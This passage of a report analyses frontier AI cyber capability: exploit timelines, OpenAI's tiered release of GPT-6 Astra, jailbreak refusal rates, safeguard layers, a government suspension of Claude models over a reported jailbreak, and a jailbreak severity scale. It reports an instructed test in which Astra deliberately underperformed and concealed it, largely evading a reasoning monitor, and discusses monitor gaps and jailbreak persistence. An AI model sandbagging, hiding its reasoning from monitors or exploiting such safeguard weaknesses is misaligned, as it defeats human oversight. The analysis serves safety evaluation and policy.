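If half of the remaining unpatched machines receive the fix every 43 days, the share still exposed after *E* days is 2^(−*E*/43). That is 62% if the exploit takes 30 days and 98% if it takes one. The change is far greater for a fleet on the Autopatch schedule, where few machines would still be exposed after 30 days but nearly all would be after six hours. Faster exploits therefore remove most of the protection that well-run organisations gained by updating promptly. Slow organisations lose less because they had less protection,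 although they remain exposed for longest.

Installing updates promptly gives no protection during the upstream patch gap. The six Firefox versions in Epoch AI's test were each current for about a week, so an attack ready within 48 hours of a release would have worked for roughly five more days against people who had installed every available update, a period only Mozilla could have shortened.

### What each remedy costs

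Mozilla has already moved its smaller Firefox updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, and since September it has planned a new main version every two weeks instead of every month (Sneddon, 2026, *Firefox is getting updates twice as fast from September*). TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule* (2026) quotes a Mozilla director calling the new schedule an "experiment" for now. Chrome also ships weekly updates.

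A weekly schedule leaves less time for testing, and Antipov reports that browsers still need several days of testing before release. Even if fixes needed no testing and were ready at random times during the week, they would wait an average of three and a half days for release, which is longer than GLM 5.3 needed.

Vendors can also withhold details. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Mozilla again holds back its regression tests, which check that an old flaw has not returned, until the update is out. It also restricts access to bug reports until most users have updated, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). Secrecy makes it harder for outside contributors to check a fix before it ships, and such checking is one of the advantages of open-source development.

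The evidence suggests that withholding details will slow capable models but not stop them. Mythos Preview wrote its eight Firefox exploits without the regression tests or bug reports, and its eight Windows exploits without any source code. Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a developer who found that AI agents could locate a flaw from a rough idea of it. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that even a vague early warning to users may carry some risk.

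Another proposal is to publish fixes separately if an attacker could combine the flaws they repair. Mozilla plans to release fixes for different layers of Firefox's protection at different times, so that a published fix would give an attacker only one part of a complete attack. Antipov reports that this requires coordinating several development processes, that Mozilla does not want it to slow repairs, and that the company has set no start date. In Epoch AI's experiment, however, GLM 5.3 found the missing part by itself, so staggered fixes will help only if such unpublished flaws become rare. Mozilla hopes to make them rare by searching for them first with stronger models.

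Automatic updates reduce the delay after release. Firefox downloads them in the background but has to restart before they take effect, and users may postpone the restart. Forcing it would interrupt their work. Axios notes that organisations often test patches first to avoid system crashes, and that many fixes require downtime. An organisation that skips the tests installs the fix sooner but runs a higher risk that a faulty update will crash its systems.

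Xiao and colleagues think it is more durable to reduce the number of exploitable flaws by rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit. Rewriting established software is slow, and they acknowledge that it would not remove every flaw. It also does little for equipment already in use. If a medical device can be updated only during its next maintenance window, releasing a patch earlier does not get it installed sooner and gives attackers more time to study it.

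## GPT-6 Astra: a model judged critical and released in tiers

While fixes take weeks to reach users, developers can limit who gets help exploiting the flaws. Anthropic did this in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. On 1 September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest rating on its own scale of cyber capability, but released it to the public two days later. OpenAI argued that ordinary users would get far less offensive help than the test scores implied, because safeguards would block most of it and would be loosened only for vetted users.

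### From a rating to a release decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, links a model's abilities to the protections it needs. It has two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical. The wording below follows the framework's April 2025 version for High and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for Critical. A hardened system is one whose makers or owners have added protections against attack.

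| Level | Ability that reaches it | What OpenAI must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal | Sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release |

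Neither rating forbids a release, but OpenAI has to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework doesn't specify how small the remaining risk must be. OpenAI's staff write an internal report on the safeguards, the company's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the report, because the full version contains details that could help attackers.

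The same company therefore sets the threshold, measures the model and judges whether the protection is adequate. Even so, outsiders could see from the framework which threshold Astra had crossed. Anthropic had no equivalent threshold for cyber capability when it withheld Mythos Preview.

OpenAI had rated earlier models High, beginning in February 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the same rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, the main point of comparison for Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, tightened the protection of the model's weights and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI released Astra to the public 27 days after the announcement.

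### A perfect score on ExploitBench

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each flaw. The model earned full marks for a flaw if any attempt ended in full control, and otherwise a sixteenth of the marks for each distinct marker it reached across the five attempts. A perfect score means that Astra gained full control in at least one attempt at every flaw.

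A perfect score does not mean Astra succeeded on every attempt. If a model has probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt at a flaw, its probability of earning full marks for that flaw over five attempts is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. A model that succeeded on 56% of its attempts at each flaw would have about an even chance of a perfect score. Anthropic reported the average number of markers its models reached, so its ExploitBench figures for Claude Mythos 5 are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

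OpenAI also warned that Astra's memory of published flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to gain full control. The scoring counted this as a success. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning-effort setting, so the benchmark can no longer show whether a later model is better.

To reduce the contamination, OpenAI built a replacement set from 20 high-severity flaws in the same engine, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra gained full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit, so it did more than repeat published work. The new set still covers only one program, about which researchers have published a great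 deal.

ExploitGym has stricter rules on how a model can succeed. The version OpenAI used has 869 challenges: 502 in ordinary C and C++ programs, 186 in the Linux kernel and 181 in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. To get any credit, it must run its own code on the target and recover a hidden string, and an AI judge must confirm that it used the intended flaw.

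Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Mythos Preview had earlier exploited 157 of 898 flaws, or 17%, but under a two-hour limit. OpenAI limited tokens instead of time, so the gap between the two models is partly due to the different limits.

Models are less likely to have memorized the answers to two further test sets. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what compiled programs do without their source code, and its developers never published the 19 programs it uses. Astra fully solved 99.2% of the tasks within four tries, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Sandbox Bench, OpenAI chose 22 targets of the kinds it uses to contain its own systems. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

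### Two hardened products, attacked without guidance

To be rated Critical, a model must exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in hardened systems, or carry out a complete new attack, without a person guiding it. Exploiting a known flaw is not enough. OpenAI's security experts therefore had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. Astra worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with web access and up to 64 subagents to share the work.

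Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and gained control outside the sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked the model to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from a limited account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI did not name the two products, but it reported the flaws to their makers.

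These results come closest to meeting the definition, and they show that Astra could do the whole job alone on at least two real products. However, two products are not "many hardened real-world critical systems", and outsiders cannot judge how well protected an unnamed product was. OpenAI also used a lot of computing power, which a small criminal group might not be able to afford.

The Critical rating still seems reasonable, because imposing stricter safeguards than Astra needed would be a less serious mistake than rating it too low and possibly releasing a dangerous model with protections designed for a weaker one. The UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy result later added evidence on complete attacks, but OpenAI did not have that result in September.

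When researchers told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that tried to conceal its abilities. Astra hid its abilities only on instruction, and any concealment in the cyber tests would mean that its true ability is even higher than its Critical scores suggest. The problem matters more for future models, because concealment could change the rating of a model that scores just below the threshold.

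### What Irregular found from outside

Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive cyber ability, worked with OpenAI to evaluate Astra before its release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three sets of tests. FrontierCyber uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and grades each challenge by predicted difficulty. CyScenarioBench consists of ten long, multi-stage attacks that require the model to plan and recover from mistakes. The Atomic Challenges are 22 narrower tasks.

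| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
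| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as its predecessor. Some of its successes used zero-days in browsers, phones and databases. This range of targets supports the "many systems" part of the Critical definition better than OpenAI's two expert-led tests do. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

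The score of zero out of seven on the Elite challenges is only weak evidence of a limit, because the true success rate on such challenges could be as high as 41%. Irregular's difficulty predictions also fit the results poorly. Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on Easy ones.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of the browser and the operating system. The two companies may have different standards for "hardened", and they tested under different conditions. For example, one of Irregular's successful browser attacks ran with the sandbox switched off, while OpenAI's team required the attack to escape it. Until someone repeats the tests on named products under agreed conditions, the safest reading is that Astra can break some well-protected systems with enough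 time and computing power, but not reliably.

Evasion was the only skill in which Astra did not improve on GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who gets into a network still has to stay unnoticed, so the risk to an organisation with a competent security team probably rose less than the exploitation scores did.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

Seven months before Astra, OpenAI proposed to decide which cyber requests to allow partly by who was asking, because defenders and intruders make similar requests. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the scheme on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The scheme still prohibited approved users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or testing systems without permission.

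By the middle of the year, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels. The default version was for work such as reviewing code and writing patches. Trusted Access added tasks such as malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw was real. A specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised attacks and came with stronger checks.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders were still complaining because many faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI had launched Daybreak, a broader programme for defenders, in May. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates the programme's two access tiers to 10 August.

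The tiers differ in which layer of protection they remove. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue, as first designed, switched off the filters around general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The models could still refuse requests because they had been trained to. Daybreak Red gave access to specialised models that OpenAI had trained to refuse less, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

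OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters therefore had almost no effect on how many of these most sensitive requests the model completed, but changing the training led it to complete nearly all of them.

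### One model with several risk profiles

Blue access made far more difference to ordinary security work, as the completion rates in OpenAI's system card show.

| Kind of request | Astra, standard access | Astra, Blue access | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, analysing and patching flaws | Below 100% | 100% | Below 100% | 100% |
| Building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% | 5% | 90% |
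| Authorised attack exercises | 7.4% | 76.9% | 8% | 66% |
| Advanced requests | – | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

A trusted user who asked Astra for a proof-of-concept exploit was about 38 times as likely to get one as an ordinary user, even though the weights were the same. OpenAI notes that its published Astra scores on exploit development reflect Blue access, "not the default production configuration". Anyone who judges the product on sale by its 100% score on ExploitBench will therefore greatly overestimate what it does for an ordinary user who asks plainly.

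An assessment of Astra therefore needs to consider the capability available to at least four kinds of user. An ordinary user gets help with defensive tasks and little help with exploits. A user whose account OpenAI has flagged gets less help, because the model refuses most dual-use requests it would usually allow. A trusted user gets much of the capability measured by the published scores. An attacker who bypasses the safeguards or steals a trusted account may get nearly as much as a trusted user without passing any check. The scores do not show how many people fall into each group.

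### Who gets through the checks

An organisation applies with a form that describes its security work. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside identity company verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides whether it is suitable. Individuals must be adults and verify their identity. OpenAI also considers the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others, and does not approve everyone.

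After approval, an administrator must still switch the access on for named users or projects. Customers may use it only for their own authorised security work, so they cannot build it into a product for others or sell it as a service. Since 1 September, individual members have needed hardware security keys, physical devices that prevent someone from logging in with a stolen password alone. OpenAI monitors all tiers and says some high-risk requests may still fail after approval.

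The most permissive arrangement is for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research that OpenAI launched on 5 November. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model is trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI started with a few approved customers because the model could greatly increase cyberattacks if the wrong people obtained it. Even organisations with Red access need separate approval, and by default they can reach the model through OpenAI's API only from network addresses they have registered.

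*OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same scaffold. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. The Linux comparison may overstate the advance, because GPT-5.6 Sol is an older general-purpose model. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber and 42.4% for Astra. Astra therefore already had most of the improvement over GPT-5.6-Cyber before the specialised training. That training may have more effect on which requests the model accepts than on its capability.

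### The argument for releasing Astra

OpenAI's case starts from two ways the model could cause severe harm. A malicious user could use it to attack hardened systems, or the model could take harmful action that no user had authorised. OpenAI examined three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It then asked how much Astra would reduce the skill, time and money each would require.

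Several layers of protection stand between a malicious user and such an attack:

- Astra's training teaches it to refuse prohibited requests, including ones disguised by a jailbreak.
- In higher-risk uses, classifiers read the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a likely problem, the system stops sending text to the user until another check has finished.
- A fast filter looks for cyber topics in every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a slower model, which can block the answer.
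- Accounts that cross a risk threshold get further review. OpenAI can restrict or ban them.

OpenAI relies mainly on training to prevent unauthorised actions by the model itself. It also uses a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task.

The argument for layered safeguards holds even if each layer misses some attacks. If four independent layers each missed 10% of attacks, all four together would miss only one in 10,000. Real layers are not independent, because a request that seems harmless may get past both the model's refusals and a filter. OpenAI trained the cyber refusals with adversarial examples and added classifiers that work from the model's internal activity instead of text, which should make the layers fail in different ways. The published tests only partly show how much their failures differ.

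### A refusal rate and a persistent attacker

The most prominent figure in the case is Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test on the model without the surrounding filters. The 95% interval for Astra is about 88% to 94%.

The gap between the two models is harder to interpret. OpenAI's automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly on them. Astra also learned from prompts by some of the same attackers. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. Astra's high overall score shows that what it learned carried over at least partly to the new attacker, but a fixed set of prompts cannot include jailbreaks people invent after the release.

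A refusal rate also describes a single attempt, and an attacker can make many. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's training, an attacker would need about 26 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 41%, five would be enough. The improvement is useful because a bypass would take about five times as many attempts, but it does not prevent one. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker may learn from refusals and a jailbreak that works once may work again for other people.

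A persistent attacker also risks losing the account, and the risk grows with each failure. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and each failure leads to a ban with probability *b*. The chance of succeeding before a ban is *s*/(*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*). With *s* at 8.5%, this is 48% if one failure in ten leads to a ban and 16% if half do. Five separate accounts would raise the 16% to 57%. OpenAI does not publish *b*, and the filters around Astra should make *s* much smaller than 8.5%. Still, the speed of enforcement and the difficulty of opening a new account can matter as much as the refusal rate.

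OpenAI's other tests come closer to this situation. In one, automated attackers adapted to Astra's answers over several turns, and the model counted as safe only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI also attacked the complete system, using an estimated 200,000 GPU hours for part of the effort. Old jailbreaks and systematic variations of them produced no working exploits on ExploitBench. New searches found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

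Four outside companies then looked for jailbreaks that unlocked prohibited help without making the model much less capable, and found none. They could see which layer had blocked each attempt, an advantage over ordinary attackers. This result is better evidence than the 91.5% figure because the companies tested the deployed combination of layers and could change their approach. However, their search lasted only a limited time. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist and, like Anthropic with Claude Fable 5, aims to make them hard to find.

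The monitoring layer is less reassuring. OpenAI found that its slower reasoning monitor performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5, but Astra can do much more harm when the monitor misses misuse. An attacker might also split a project into harmless-looking parts and spread them across several accounts. OpenAI includes this in its threat model and has expanded monitoring across conversations for high-risk users, but that would not cover an attacker who has never attracted attention.

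The monitor for unauthorised actions has gaps too. It runs alongside the model without delaying each action, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It also cannot link or pause some requests from outside developers, because nothing in them identifies which ones belong to the same conversation. OpenAI acknowledged on release day that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra followed instructions about what its written reasoning could contain in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute did not test whether Astra would use this ability to evade a monitor.

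### The cost to defenders

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. It warned that they might block legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Defenders lose a lot of help under standard access. A maintainer often needs an exploit to confirm that a reported flaw is real, but Astra fulfilled only 2.4% of such requests.

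False alarms also limit how strictly OpenAI can treat suspicious accounts. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a monitor flags 95% of attackers and 1% of everyone else, fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. Banning them all would punish mostly innocent people, many of them probably security researchers, whose requests look most like an attacker's. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to first make the model more cautious for a flagged account, or invite the user to apply for trusted access, and to ban accounts only on stronger evidence.

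Trusted access solves this problem only for people who can get it. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source library may not have the business records, or the administrator to manage the settings, that a large company can supply. OpenAI also restricts access in places it considers high-risk. The people with the longest backlog of unfixed flaws may be among those who find it hardest to qualify.

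### What an identity check can establish

A check can show that a business exists and that a person is who they claim to be, but not what that person will do next month or whether someone else has taken over the account. Hardware keys make remote theft harder, but they do not stop a dishonest employee or an intruder who already controls an approved user's computer.

Giving access to an impostor is more dangerous at each higher tier. An impostor with an ordinary account still faces Astra's refusals and filters. An impostor with GPT-5.6-Cyber would have a model that completes 95% of advanced requests, so OpenAI would depend on monitoring and the rules about permitted use. Separate approval and fixed network addresses add protection for GPT-6 Cyber, the model that refuses the fewest requests.

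Project Glasswing relies on vetting in a similar way, but Anthropic chose which organisations could join, whereas anyone can apply to Daybreak. Open applications let OpenAI reach more defenders but also give impostors more chances to gain access. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how many applicants OpenAI wrongly approves and how quickly it notices. OpenAI has published neither figure, so the identity checks are the least tested part of its public case.

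### Narrower access for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra's release. It covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, again reporting tests for Critical cyber capability and describing the safeguards.

The access rules have become stricter since August. Blue no longer loosens the safeguards on OpenAI's strongest models, according to the company's onboarding guide.

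| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Not available | Not available | Available to all approved organisations |
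| GPT-6 Cyber | Not available | Not available | Separate approval needed |

The published scores for Astra with Blue access therefore describe a combination that Blue customers do not have under these rules. To estimate what a Blue customer can do with Astra, an assessor should now start from the standard column of the completion rates. For a Red customer, the assessor should start from the Blue column and assume at least that much help. To identify the risk, an assessor needs to know the model, the date and the settings in force when the evaluators ran the test, as well as the name of the tier.

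## The June 2026 suspension of two Claude models

OpenAI decided for itself who could use GPT-6 Astra, but in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order, which was in force for 19 days, followed a report that researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. Much of the dispute was about what the jailbreak gave an attacker that other public models did not.

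### From release to restoration

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 11 June | Amazon sends administration officials a report of a Fable 5 jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for access by any foreign national; Anthropic switches both models off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets certain US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
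| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and received no objection.

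On 12 June, by the same outlet's account of Anthropic's version, the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without describing the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?*

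The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the chief executive refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had received no details and never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly right, since officials might have taken a request for evidence as a refusal.

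The government has published little of its reasoning. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. No other agency reviewed the order, and Kessler said none had to.

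The suspension's legal basis is also uncertain. The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but not the weights. The letter also applied to every foreign national, although the rule it cited concerns military-intelligence uses in a few named countries.

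While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it does not include the test results. If CAISI is right, the safeguards were already strong on 12 June, which suggests that the new classifier was not the only reason for the reversal. The order could still have been reasonable, because a very capable model with strong safeguards can pose more risk than a poor model with weak ones.

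In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let some partners resume using Mythos 5. Semafor reported that the letter did not mention Fable 5. When he lifted the controls on 30 June, he cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. The government had changed its decision about the same two models after changes to the system in which they were deployed.

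### What the jailbreak added

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that bypassed its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models on the same vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify them, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

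The comparison measures marginal capability, which is what a safeguard failure adds to the tools an attacker already has. If *J* is what someone can achieve with the jailbroken model and *B* is what they can achieve with the best alternative, the marginal capability is *J* − *B*, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. The result depends on the baseline. The jailbreak produced a list of flaws that Fable 5 refused to give when its safeguards were working, but it added nothing to what anyone could already get from GPT-5.5.

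Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. More than a hundred security leaders signed an open letter making a similar argument. The government focused instead on the capability of the model behind the safeguards. An official said that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

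The published evidence does not fully settle this disagreement. Amazon's results show the least that the technique could achieve, just as a test score shows a model's minimum ability. To find out whether it could achieve more, someone would have to try it on flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. Anthropic reported that the technique exposed no Mythos-level ability, but the comparisons it described used the flaws in Amazon's report. Those comparisons are good evidence that Amazon's findings were harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique itself was harmless.

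Anthropic says the jailbreak unlocked only requests in a "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which its classifiers block as a precaution. A minor jailbreak unlocks something within this margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

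Fable 5's classifiers are also based on marginal capability, since they are meant to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Anthropic treats finding easier flaws as low-risk, though it still blocks a large fraction of those requests. As those models improve, they will find more flaws, so a classifier trained in June would gradually become stricter than the policy requires.

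The new classifier that fixed the bypass flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, while an attacker who wanted the results the bypass had produced could get them from another model. Anthropic's own account therefore implies that its customers lost some usefulness for very little added security. The company also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to them. An order based on marginal capability would avoid that problem, since it would apply only when a jailbreak gave attackers something new.

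When the baseline moves with each public release, small increases in capability can compound into a large one. Suppose each new public model is 10% more capable than the last. A jailbreak of any one of them adds only 10% to what attackers already have, but after ten releases the baseline has risen by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6. Open-weight models make such rises permanent because nobody can recall them. Marginal capability is therefore a good guide to how urgently a developer should fix one jailbreak, but not to how much capability the public should have in total.

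### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to express how serious the finding was. On 2 July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

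| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI models the attacker needs once they know the technique | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
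| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Assessors may raise this level, for example if the jailbreak has produced a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes cases from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while getting a model to repeat an attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

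A jailbreak with no capability gain scores zero overall, and the assessor does not continue to the other axes. Riegler and colleagues say there is no gain only if a publicly available tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent scaffold and without extra expert input. The last two conditions prevent unfair comparisons. For example, small models recognised some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, but only after Fort had isolated the right function for them, so that result would not reduce a jailbreak's score to zero. Amazon's finding would score zero, based on Anthropic's figures.

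The rule also fits the scale, which Anthropic calls logarithmic in spirit. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them. If severity is the product of gain, breadth, ease and discoverability, a gain of zero makes severity zero, however well known or easy the technique is. A sum of scores needs a separate rule to give that result, because the other three axes would still add points.

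Anthropic illustrates how the baseline moves with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common logging component that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal, but the same behavior today adds nothing because every scanner detects the flaw.

Adding the scores gives each axis equal weight, which can produce odd rankings. If the other axes have a maximum of 4, as capability gain does, a well-known and easy jailbreak with a slight gain could total 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, while a confidential one that gave experts severe new abilities might total 4 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 9. The second could be worse if a state obtained it. Assessors can correct for this by raising the level, but two assessors might then disagree about the same jailbreak.

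Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that the scale ignores where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to live infrastructure than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, has the same problem because it does not reflect whether anyone is attacking a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal patching deadlines on CVSS.

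Resilient Cyber also objects to the assessed companies owning the scale. Two of Anthropic's models had just been suspended over a finding that would score zero on the company's own scale, so Anthropic has an obvious interest in a generous baseline. The newsletter's author also has an interest, as a founding member of a rival scoring project. Both objections would matter less if someone independent of the developers ran the baseline tests and published them.

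### When a judge mistakes a refusal for a breach

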